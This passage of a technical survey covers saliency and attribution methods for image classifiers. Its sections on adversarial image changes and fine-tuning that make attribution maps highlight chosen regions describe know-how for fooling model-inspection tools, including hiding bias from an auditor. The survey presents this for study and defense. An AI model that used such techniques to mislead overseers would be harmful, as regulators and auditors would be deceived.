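| | Original | Shifted |
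|---|---|---|
| Function | x₁ + x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 4 |
| Input | (1, 0) | (3, 2) |
| Output | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (1, 0) | (3, 2) |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (3, 2) |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline shifted with the data | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The change can occur even when the scores satisfy completeness. With the baseline (0, 0), the shifted function rises from −4 to 1, and the scores 3 and 2 add up to that rise of 5.

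*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* applies the same approach to an MNIST classifier with three layers of 1,024 units. One version receives pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0, with the first-layer biases adjusted so that all later activations are identical. Both classify 98.3% of the digits correctly. The gradient and Guided Backpropagation gave identical maps for the two versions, while gradient times input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros gave different maps. SmoothGrad was as stable as the method it averaged.

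Integrated Gradients with a black baseline also gave identical maps, because black moves from 0 to −1 along with the data. The researchers made these maps differ too by adding a checkerboard pattern to every image, again with a correction in the biases. They also found a shift that produces a map of their choice. For gradient times input, the shift is the desired map divided by the gradient, minus the input. To get the map (2, 5) in the example above, one adds (2, 5) − (1, 0) = (1, 5) to the input and subtracts 6 from the function. Such a shift made a hand-drawn cat appear in the map of a handwritten digit.

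If the checkerboard shift changes an Integrated Gradients map, the analyst used the wrong baseline. The method depends only on the path between the baseline and the image, so shifting both by the same amount never changes the map. After the shift, the checkerboard itself corresponds to a black image, and using it as the baseline restores the original map exactly. But the analyst has to know how the data were encoded to choose the right baseline. Many ImageNet classifiers, for example, receive images with the average color subtracted, so a baseline of zeros stands for a medium gray instead of black. Gradient times input has no baseline to adjust and always treats 0 as the absence of a feature.

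The researchers consider normalizing the data, which would undo the shifts they tried but not every possible transformation. More generally, Sarpong and Commey ask researchers in their survey to report the baseline and similar choices along with the map.

### Adding one function to every logit

The input shift does not change the gradient, but a different change can give the gradient any value. The softmax function computes the probability of label i as exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where the z's are the logits. Adding the same amount t to every logit multiplies the numerator and the denominator by exp(t), so the probabilities stay the same. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that t can be any function of the image, not just a constant.

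Suppose the junco logit is 2x₁ and the chickadee logit is 0, so the probability of "junco" depends only on x₁. Adding 10x₂ to both logits doesn't change the probabilities. But the gradient of the junco logit changes from (2, 0) to (2, 10), so x₂ now seems five times as important as x₁.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, built such a network from VGG19, a 19-layer relative of VGG-16. They summed the activations at the upper left position of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to all the logits. In their examples, the altered network's Grad-CAM map highlighted the upper left corner whether the target class was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. When they computed Grad-CAM from the probabilities instead, the maps were the same as before the alteration. Further training would not remove the added term,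 because the training loss depends only on the probabilities, which the term doesn't change.

Nobody adds such a term by accident, but training does little to prevent one from developing, because it doesn't change the network's outputs. An earlier paper by the same two researchers, *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), notes that two training runs could produce networks with the same outputs and different logit gradients. How large this effect is in ordinary networks remains unclear.

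The map of the altered network is a correct map of the junco logit, but the label depends only on the differences between logits. Explaining the probability instead avoids this problem but has another drawback besides the one Simonyan and colleagues pointed out. The loss is calculated from the probabilities, and its derivatives are close to zero when the network is very confident. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that small disturbances can then dominate the map.

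They also show that gradients of the loss can change drastically while the loss barely changes. Adding ε sin(mx) to the loss changes it by at most ε, but changes the derivative by up to mε. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001 and the derivative by up to 10.

The experimental evidence doesn't settle which target to choose. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that gradient-based methods and methods like Integrated Gradients located the relevant region better when explaining logits, while methods in the Grad-CAM family tended to do better with probabilities. A third option is to explain the difference between two logits, such as junco minus chickadee. Any function added to both logits cancels out, and the difference doesn't flatten when the network assigns one class a probability near 1.

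Logit gradients often outline the object, which is puzzling if training leaves them so free. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a classifier's logits also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like. The gradient would then point toward changes that make an image more typical of its class, whether or not those changes help distinguish it from other classes. To test this, they trained versions of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. An extra training term improved this implicit model in one version and made it worse in another. The gradients were better at identifying pixels the classifier could do without in the first version, and worse in the second.

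The improved network's gradients were even better than the ordinary network's own gradients at finding pixels the ordinary network didn't need. This fits the idea that logit gradients largely reflect the data. But a network trained simply to have small gradients also did well on these tests, so smoothness may explain much of the result. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients for interpretation at all. That seems too strict, because using the difference between two logits removes the ambiguity they proved.

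### Changing the image slightly

The tests so far changed the network and kept the image the same, apart from its encoding. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, kept the network fixed and searched for small changes to the image that would alter the map as much as possible. They limited the change to each pixel value, typically to 8 brightness levels out of 255, and required the predicted label to stay the same. Their algorithm took up to 300 small steps, each in the direction that most increased the difference between the new map and the original.

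Three attacks targeted the maps of 512 ImageNet photographs, produced for a small classifier called SqueezeNet using the gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. The first attack lowered the scores of the highest-ranked pixels, the second moved the map's center of mass as far as possible, and the third shifted the scores toward a chosen region. In a photograph of a trailer truck, the third attack moved the focus of all three maps to a cloud above the truck, and the network still classified the photograph as "trailer truck". Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack.

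To explain the effect, Ghorbani and colleagues consider a network with a single unit, S(x) = g(w · x), where g is a curved function. Its gradient is w · g′(w · x). If every input changes by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, w · x changes by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For a weight vector of length 1 with n equal weights, that sum is √n, which is 28 for an MNIST digit with 784 pixels and 388 for a color photograph with 150,528 values. The same invisible change per pixel therefore changes w · x about 14 times as much for the photograph. The attacks were indeed less effective on CIFAR-10, whose images are much smaller than ImageNet's.

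This calculation explains how much the scores can change, but not how they can move from a truck to a cloud. With one unit, every score changes by the same factor, so the map looks the same after normalization. The pattern can change only if the network has several units that respond to different pixels and a small step changes which of them are active.

### Why the maps can change so abruptly

The maximum of two inputs is about the simplest function whose gradient map can change while its output stays the same. A ReLU network can compute it exactly, as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Changing each input by 0.01, from (1.00, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.00), leaves the output at 1.00 but changes the gradient from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so all the importance moves from the first input to the second.

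In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed how far one can push this. They take one image x, a target map hᵗ that belongs to a different image, and search for an altered image x′ that minimizes

‖h(x′) − hᵗ‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖².

Here h is the attribution method, g is the network's output and γ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term makes the new map resemble the target. The second keeps the scores of all labels nearly constant, which is stricter than keeping only the top label. The search requires the network's second derivative, which is zero almost everywhere for ReLUs. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore replaced each ReLU during the search with a rounded version called softplus, (1/β) log(1 + exp(βz)). A larger β makes the bend sharper. Afterwards they tested the altered image on the original ReLU network.

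They ran the attack on 100 images for each of six methods, including Integrated Gradients, LRP with the z⁺ rule and Guided Backpropagation. The maps closely resembled the targets, and the altered images looked like the originals. VGG-16 gave every altered image the same label as its original, and the median change in its output was on the order of 0.001. In one case, they produced a map that spelled out a sentence announcing the manipulation. Results were similar for three other networks. Changing the image can therefore manipulate even a map that hardly depends on a network's higher layers, such as that of Guided Backpropagation.

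For the gradient, Dombrowski and colleagues trace the problem to geometry. All images with the same output form a surface, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, a short step along it turns the gradient a long way while the output stays constant. On a network with softplus units, they proved for the gradient scaled to length 1 that

‖h(p) − h(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, p₀) ≤ βC · d(p, p₀),

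where λ is the largest curvature of the surface near p, d is the distance between the two images along the surface and C depends on the weights. The proof also requires that the gradient stays above some minimum length and that this part of the surface is connected. ReLUs correspond to an infinite β, so the theorem gives no limit for them.

The bound suggests fixing this by computing the map with softplus units and a small β, while still using the original network for predictions. Dombrowski and colleagues found that a β of about 1 works well. The table shows the gradient of the maximum function when softplus replaces its ReLU.

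| β | Gradient at (1.00, 0.99) | Gradient at (0.99, 1.00) | Gradient at (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 100 | (0.73, 0.27) | (0.27, 0.73) | (1.00, 0.00) |
| 1 | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.95, 0.05) |

With β = 1, the two neighboring points have almost the same map. In the experiments, lowering β restored the original map for all the methods. SmoothGrad had a similar effect, and for a network with a single unit the two techniques are equivalent if SmoothGrad averages infinitely many samples. Smoothing with softplus takes one pass through the network, compared with 10 to 50 for SmoothGrad. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map directly, but this works much less well.

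The last column shows a drawback of smoothing. At (3, 0), a small change to x₂ has no effect on the maximum, yet x₂ gets a score of 0.05 because the map now describes a function that the network does not compute. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) proposes putting the smooth units into the network itself, so that the map and the prediction come from the same function. Each layer has its own β, which training can adjust, with a penalty on high values.

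### Changing the network by further training

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, altered the network so that its maps would be misleading for nearly every image, including images the attacker never sees. They fine-tuned VGG19, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 on ImageNet with a two-part loss. One part is the usual classification loss, and the other trains the network to produce a chosen kind of map, such as one that always highlights the border of the image.

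On 10,000 validation images, this made Grad-CAM highlight the frame in 89% of cases for VGG19, 97% for ResNet-50 and 82% for DenseNet-121. Another version swapped the maps for "African elephant" and "firetruck" in pictures that contained both. When it targeted LRP, it succeeded on about 95% of the test pictures for VGG19 but on none for DenseNet-121. Across all versions, top-1 accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points. An attack on one method often worked on others too, especially when it targeted LRP.

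Further training might have changed what the networks use, in which case the new maps could be right. Heo and colleagues checked this for one manipulated DenseNet-121, whose training had suppressed the pixels that Grad-CAM originally ranked highest. They altered pixels in order of importance and recorded how the prediction weakened. The original map's ranking worked about equally well on both networks, but the new map's ranking did worse than a random order, so the new map was wrong for this network. In another experiment, LRP showed that an income classifier relied on race and sex until Heo and colleagues manipulated the classifier. They say the new map disguises the same bias, which is plausible, but they do not report the pixel-altering check or an equivalent for this classifier.

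Grad-CAM passed the weight randomization test of Adebayo and colleagues, and the manipulation does not contradict that result. The map still depends on the weights, but an attacker can choose weights that make the map misleading. SmoothGrad was harder to manipulate. VGG19 lost about 10% of its top-5 accuracy before its SmoothGrad maps looked convincingly wrong. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose correct label is among the model's top five predictions.

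### Do these failures need an adversary?

Engineers examining their own network have no reason to sabotage its maps, but random noise can also change them. As a control, Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8. For all three methods, the maps before and after shared on average fewer than 30% of their 1,000 highest-scoring pixels, compared with about 2% expected for unrelated maps of a photograph this size. The overall shape of the maps changed little. Ordinary noise is therefore enough to change which individual pixels stand out, but moving the focus from a truck to a cloud takes a deliberate search.

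In an audit, by contrast, a company may have to show a regulator that its model ignores race. The company controls both the model and the maps, and it has a motive to make the maps look good. The regulator can't compare them with maps from an earlier version of the model if the company hasn't disclosed that version. The results of Heo and colleagues are therefore a serious problem for audits, even if no honest engineer ever runs into them. Developers of new methods now sometimes test them against such attacks, as they did with sharing ratio decomposition, a method for mapping what drives a single unit.

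Ghorbani and colleagues also defend the methods they attacked. They argue that the gradient measures sensitivity correctly both before and after the attack, and that the network is fragile. They are right about the gradient, as the maximum function shows, since both of its gradients are correct. But a correct gradient map can still be useless to a doctor who wants to know where in a scan the evidence lies, because the map may differ for a scan that looks exactly the same.

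### One score for opposite behavior

The opposite failure can occur without an attacker or a change to the image. Four functions of a single input t illustrate this, with a baseline of 0 and an input value of 1. Because t is the only input, Integrated Gradients always assigns it the whole difference f(1) − f(0).

| Function | f(0) | f(1) | f(1.1) | Integrated Gradients score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
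| t | 0 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 3t up to t = 0.5, then 2 − t | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 2t up to t = 0.5, then 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 − 11t up to t = 0.5, then t | 6 | 1 | 1.1 | −5 |

The first two functions have the same values at the baseline and the input, but opposite slopes at the input. The second function's gradient is 3 over the first half of the path and −1 over the second half, so it averages 1, the same as the first function's. Raising the input to 1.1 raises the first function, lowers the second and leaves the third unchanged, yet all three have a score of 1. The first and last functions are identical from 0.5 upward, but their scores have opposite signs.

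Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turned examples of this kind into a general theorem, which the journal PNAS later published. It concerns attribution methods with two properties:

- **Complete:** the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, or from the average output if the baseline is a whole set of inputs.
- **Linear:** if a model is a sum of functions of one input each, every input gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

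Integrated Gradients has both properties. So does SHAP, a popular family of methods that applies the cost-sharing idea behind Shapley–Shubik to a model's inputs.

The theorem is about whether a person can infer from the scores how the model behaves when one input changes by up to some amount δ. It applies when part of the baseline lies outside the range of values within δ of the input and the model could be any member of a sufficiently rich class. The class must include models that behave in a given way within that range and consist of two linear pieces outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition because they can represent any piecewise linear function.

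Now take any two ways in which the model might behave within the range, such as rising and falling. A person applies some rule that looks only at the scores and decides between the two. Let a be the rule's chance of being right for the rising model on which it does worst, and b the same for falling models. The theorem states that

a + b ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin gives a = b = ½, and always answering "rising" gives a = 1 and b = 0. Both methods ignore the scores, and no rule that uses the scores can guarantee a better result than either.

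The proof constructs models like those in the table. For any behavior near the input and any score, there is a model that has both, because the model's behavior between the baseline and the neighborhood of the input can vary enough to produce that score. Bilodeau and colleagues choose a rising and a falling model with the same scores. Any rule based on the scores must give the same answer for both, so any gain in accuracy on one model is an equal loss on the other.

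The theorem does not apply to a pixel that already equals the baseline, such as a black pixel with a black baseline, because the first condition fails. The score for such a pixel is still uninformative, since Integrated Gradients always sets it to 0.

### What the theorem covers and what to do instead

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two practical problems. In algorithmic recourse, a person wants to know which way to change an input to get a better result, for example whether a higher credit score would help a loan application. In spurious feature detection, a person wants to know whether the output depends at all on something irrelevant, such as a watermark on an X-ray. Raising an input with a positive score may not raise the output, and the output may still depend on an input with a score of zero.

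Despite the theorem, a score of 1 in the table correctly describes how far the output moved between the baseline and the input. If the model is a sum of one-input functions, the score also gives the exact effect of returning that input to its baseline. But a share of the output does not reliably predict the effect of other changes. It does for a linear model, which may be why reading it as a prediction seems so natural.

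A worst-case guarantee can also be too pessimistic about trained networks, which are not designed to mislead attribution methods. Bilodeau and colleagues address this with a much simpler class of models, axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution. Under their assumptions about the baseline, the sign of the attribution score disagrees with the sign of the slope at x = 1 for 25% to 50% of the models.

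They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10), and chose 20 test examples per dataset. To obtain the right answer, they changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and observed the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a linear model to the outputs for slightly altered copies of the input) sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method was close to random guessing.

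The results for images are weaker evidence than they appear. Each question was about one pixel from a sample of ten, but people almost always use saliency maps to look at regions, such as the junco's bill. A map could be uninformative about each pixel and still identify the region that matters. The theorem also extends to groups of inputs, however, so there is no guarantee for regions either.

The theorem does not cover methods that are not complete, including the gradient, SmoothGrad, LIME, Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and occlusion. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always reveals whether the output is sensitive to sufficiently small changes in an input. For larger changes it can fail, as the saturated network showed. The theorem gives no evidence that the other methods work. Two later descriptions misstate the theorem's scope. Sarpong and Commey present it as a result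 about all attribution methods, and a 2026 paper on correlated features describes it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. In fact, Integrated Gradients has both properties, and the theorem is about such methods.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely, then testing it directly by running the model on many altered inputs. If a model's output cannot change faster than its input, it takes few runs to find out whether the model responds to a given input. Suppose the input may change by up to 5% and only output changes of at least 1% matter. By their formula, n random trials detect such a response with probability 1 − (1 − 0.4)ⁿ, which is 92% for five trials, and produce no false positives.

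The number of model runs required grows exponentially with the number of inputs that can change together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%, and real watermarks are far larger. Their guarantee is therefore impractical for most questions about images unless the user restricts the changes, for example to removing the whole watermark at once. That takes one additional run per image but tests only the effect of removal.

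### Correlated features and retrained networks

In May 2026, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved a different result about features that carry similar information, such as a loan applicant's income and debt-to-income ratio. It concerns rankings of features by their importance to a model over a whole dataset. The paper defines three properties of such a ranking:

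- **Faithful:** if feature j has a higher score than feature k in a model, the ranking places j above k.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that training might produce.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts one of any two features above the other, with no ties.

"Complete" here does not mean that the scores add up to the output. The theorem's only assumption about the models is what the paper calls the Rashomon property: for any two features j and k in the same correlated group, one possible model gives j the higher score and another gives k the higher score. No ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete. If a complete ranking puts j above k, stability requires that order for all models, so the ranking is not faithful to the model that scores k higher. The proof assistant Lean has verified the theorem.

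Caraker and colleagues derive this assumption for features that are interchangeable in the data, provided that swapping them turns one possible model into another and that training favors neither. They argue only informally for one step, that the two scores almost never tie. For neural networks, they claim the result only where training makes one feature of each group dominant. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had feature rankings that were unstable under retraining. They propose averaging the scores of at least 25 separately trained models and reporting features as tied when the average does not separate them.

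Most of the result does not carry over to saliency maps, even though neighboring pixels are strongly correlated. The derivation of the Rashomon property requires interchangeable features, but swapping two pixels in every image would disrupt the local patterns that a convolutional network's filters respond to. Ranking pixel positions over the whole dataset is also of little interest, because the same position may show a bird's bill in one photograph and a branch in the next.

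The core argument still works for a single image if two trained networks rank the same two pixels in opposite orders, because one fixed map cannot be faithful to both networks. But someone who asks what a particular network used to recognize a junco only needs a map that is faithful to that network. A map that changes after retraining may be correct each time, because one network may rely on the bill and another on the neighboring patch of the head. An average over 25 networks would show both regions, which could mislead an engineer debugging one network.

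## Removing the highlighted pixels and measuring the output

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering questions about a network by running it on altered inputs. Removal tests evaluate saliency maps this way. If a map of the junco gives its highest scores to the pixels that matter most, covering those pixels should quickly lower the network's output for "junco". Randomization tests can't check this, because a map can depend on every weight and still highlight pixels whose removal changes nothing.

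### Scoring a map by removal

The most common removal tests are deletion and insertion, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced in 2018 with RISE, an attribution method based on random masks. In the deletion test, an experimenter covers the pixels in order of their attribution score, highest first, and records the network's output after each step. The result is the area under the curve of these outputs, as *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (2023) describes, and a smaller area is better because it means the output fell faster. The insertion test starts with a fully covered image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

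Suppose the junco photograph consists of four patches. The probability of "junco" is 0 when all four are covered. Restoring the head adds 0.5, the body 0.3, the branch 0.1 and the sky 0. Map A ranks the patches head, body, branch, sky, and map B ranks them branch, head, body, sky.

| Patches covered or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, map A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
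| Deletion, map B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Insertion, map A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.66 |
| Insertion, map B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.51 |

Each step covers a quarter of the image, so it adds a quarter of the average of the outputs at its start and end to the area. For map A's deletion curve, the area is ¼ × (0.65 + 0.25 + 0.05 + 0) ≈ 0.24.

Map A scores better on both tests. The two results must agree here because the contributions of the patches add up, so the two areas total 0.9 for any map. In a real network the results can differ. If either the head or the body were enough for an output of 0.9, restoring the head would raise the insertion curve at once, but the deletion curve would stay high until both were covered.

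Deletion and insertion use only the order of the scores, while faithfulness correlation also uses their size. The experimenter covers a random set of pixels, adds up the map's scores for that set and records how far the output falls. Faithfulness correlation is the correlation between these sums and drops over many random sets. Suppose map A's scores for the head, body, branch and sky are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, and map B's are 0.3, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.

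| Covered pair | Drop in output | Sum in map A | Sum in map B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head, body | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Head, branch | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Head, sky | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Body, branch | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Body, sky | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Branch, sky | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The correlation is 1 for map A and 0.19 for map B.

### Images with holes

A photograph with gray holes is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall because of the holes themselves rather than the loss of what they hide. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean color, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed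 for the label was still there, and the original network failed because it had not been trained on such images.

This confusion can favor some maps over others. The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) reports a deletion test on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 in which Integrated Gradients lowered the output fastest at first and then stalled. It compares the early drop to adversarial examples, where small changes to sensitive pixels change a network's prediction without hiding the object. Occlusion and LRP did not have this problem.

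The fill is supposed to stand for missing information, but some fills do this badly. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compares eight ways of coloring covered segments. Giving each segment its own average color hid less from the network than using one color for all of them, especially when the segments were small. The likely reason is that many small patches of average color form a coarse copy of the photograph.

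The choice of fill can also change which attribution method scores best. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, ran the deletion test on a ResNet-50 for more than 15 methods, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and fills such as noise, black, the mean color and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the fill.

They proved that this happens even for linear models. The earlier investment example shows why. Setting an investment to zero changes the forecast more for the large bond than for the small startup stake, so a test with a zero fill favors maps that rank the bond first, such as gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion. Adding a random amount of up to $1 to an investment instead changes the forecast more for the startup, which favors the gradient and SmoothGrad. The first fill measures "use" as share and the second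 as sensitivity.

A method also scores better when its baseline matches the fill used in the test. Petsiuk and colleagues' released code uses black for deletion and a blurred image for insertion. *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (2024) reports that its method, a relative of Integrated Gradients, scored best with that combination of baselines, although the maps looked much the same with other baselines.

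The insertion ranking changed less when Picard and colleagues varied the fill, but for a bad reason. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of fill, and 80% of a typical map's insertion score came from images very unlike the training data. The test therefore favors whichever map produces images resembling the training data soonest.

A good fill would remove the information and still produce a normal-looking image. Picard and colleagues found that none of the existing fills they tested did both, including inpainting, which uses a second model to paint in plausible content. They propose generating, for each network, a fill that produces almost no activity in the network's second-to-last layer. By their own measures, this fill is a better compromise but not a complete solution. Until a fill meets both requirements, a method that outscores others under a single fill has only weak evidence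 that its maps are more faithful.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues turned their retraining experiment into a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of each image's pixels with the mean color.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images.

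Lower accuracy indicates a better map. They tested 18 methods and variants with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Food-101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (bird species), and trained five networks for each combination. As controls, they removed pixels at random and according to a Sobel filter, a simple edge detector. The table shows accuracy in percent after removing 90% of the pixels.

| Ranking of pixels | ImageNet | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
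|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.7 | 84.5 | 66.7 |
| Random | 63.5 | 68.4 | 38.1 |
| Sobel edge detector | 65.9 | 69.6 | 44.3 |
| Gradient | 66.8 | 78.4 | 56.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2 | 80.9 | 60.3 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.4 | 75.7 | 59.8 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (gradient) | 11.1 | 8.3 | 12.4 |
| VarGrad (gradient) | 10.4 | 15.7 | 9.2 |

By this measure, three of the best-known methods did worse than random removal. Hooker and colleagues write that this held at every fraction of pixels removed, but their figures show Guided Backpropagation slightly ahead of random removal on all three datasets at 10%. The methods also did worse because the pixels were ranked by signed score, so those with strong evidence against the label counted as the least important. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores first, which ranks pixels by the size of the score alone, the same methods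 did slightly better than random.

SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. The two are nearly the same if the gradients average about zero, because the mean of the squares equals the variance plus the square of the mean. Both tended to remove whole objects, while the weaker methods removed pixels scattered over the image. Hooker and colleagues left the reason for the large difference in performance to future work.

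Retraining solves the problem of unfamiliar images, but the new network may use different pixels from the original. Suppose two pixels always have the same value, this value determines the label, and the original network reads only the first. A correct map marks the first pixel. When ROAR removes it, the new network learns to read the second, and accuracy stays at 100%. A wrong map that marks the second pixel gets the same result. ROAR measures the information that the data lose when the highlighted pixels are removed, which can differ from the information the original network used.

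Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one being explained and that redundant pixels can make a good map score badly. They tested removing several fractions of the pixels because they expect accuracy to drop suddenly once all the redundant ones are gone. But this works only if the map also ranks the redundant pixels high, and a faithful map would give a score of zero to any that the original network doesn't use.

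### Holes that give away the label

A retrained network can also learn from the position of the holes, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that has to tell whether an object is on the left or the right. A perfect map highlights the whole object, so removing the highlighted pixels leaves a hole where the object was. The retrained network uses the hole's position to answer correctly, and ROAR therefore gives the perfect map a bad score.

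Rong and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by training a ResNet-18 on the masks alone, black-and-white images showing which pixels a method would remove. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full photographs. Random masks contain no information about the label, so this leak may partly explain why random removal beat attribution methods in ROAR.

They also derived how the leak enters the result. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the altered image. I(a; b) is the mutual information, a measure of how much a reveals about b. Then

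I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask. The third is the information the mask would add to the altered image. If every hole has the same color, the mask can be recovered from the altered image, so the third term is zero and the information leaked by the mask counts in full.

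The remedy is to fill in the missing pixels in a way that hides the mask. Rong and colleagues set each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbors, where the four direct neighbors count 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. When some neighbors are missing too, the averages form a system of linear equations, which a computer solves quickly. They add a little random noise to make the filled pixels harder to recognize.

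To check the effect, Rong and colleagues ranked eight methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. With retraining, the rank correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 for a fixed color and 0.61 for the new fill. The new fill also meant that retraining made little difference, since rankings with and without retraining correlated at 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders. They therefore dropped retraining and called the resulting test ROAD, for "remove and debias". It evaluates a method in 33 seconds, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR.

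ROAD goes back to testing the original network, so it partly answers the objection about redundant pixels. If the network reads a pixel in one corner and ignores its duplicate in another, removing the first now changes the output. But if the duplicate is right next to it, the fill largely restores the missing value, and the output may barely change. The agreement between the two removal orders is encouraging because it shows that the test is consistent, but its ranking could still be wrong.

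### A bias toward blurry maps

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a bias that affects both tests. They ran ROAR on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, removing pixels according to two rankings that contain no information about any network. One ranking selects random single pixels, and the other selects a random rectangle of the same area. With half the image removed, retrained networks reached 71% accuracy for the scattered pixels and 28% for the rectangle. With 90% removed, the figures were 62% and 5%. The pixels left around scattered holes show roughly what was there, while a rectangle can hide the whole bird.

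When a map is blurred, the pixels removed form connected areas, more like the rectangle. In a 2026 update of their paper, Song and colleagues report that blurring improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81, across several methods and three datasets. Before any blurring, the smoothness of a method's masks explained 82 to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had reported the same effect for its own method, which matched Grad-CAM after smoothing.

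Song and colleagues argue that blurring can't add information about the network because it uses only the map. This is true, but blurring may still help the map locate regions by averaging out noise, so an improvement isn't always spurious. The random rectangle is more convincing evidence because it contains no information to bring out.

Randomization tests are needed to catch maps that do well in removal tests without depending on the network. A rectangle drawn without looking at the network stays the same when the weights change, so it fails the weight randomization test however well it does in a removal test. Binder and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation similarly did well under occlusion but badly under randomization.

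### Benchmarks on vision transformers

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on ResNet-50 and seven other networks, which were either transformers or convolution-transformer hybrids. The faithfulness correlation was close to zero throughout, with averages between −0.072 and 0.085, and there was no statistical evidence that any method did better than another (p = 0.57).

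The settings explain much of this. Each image had 20 repetitions, and each repetition changed 224 of the 50,176 pixels, less than half a percent. With 20 pairs of unrelated numbers, the correlation has a standard deviation of 1/√19, or 0.23. The scores for single images varied by 0.22 to 0.25, about what chance would produce. Nishankar and colleagues rightly limit their conclusion to these settings, which differ from the software's defaults only in having fewer repetitions.

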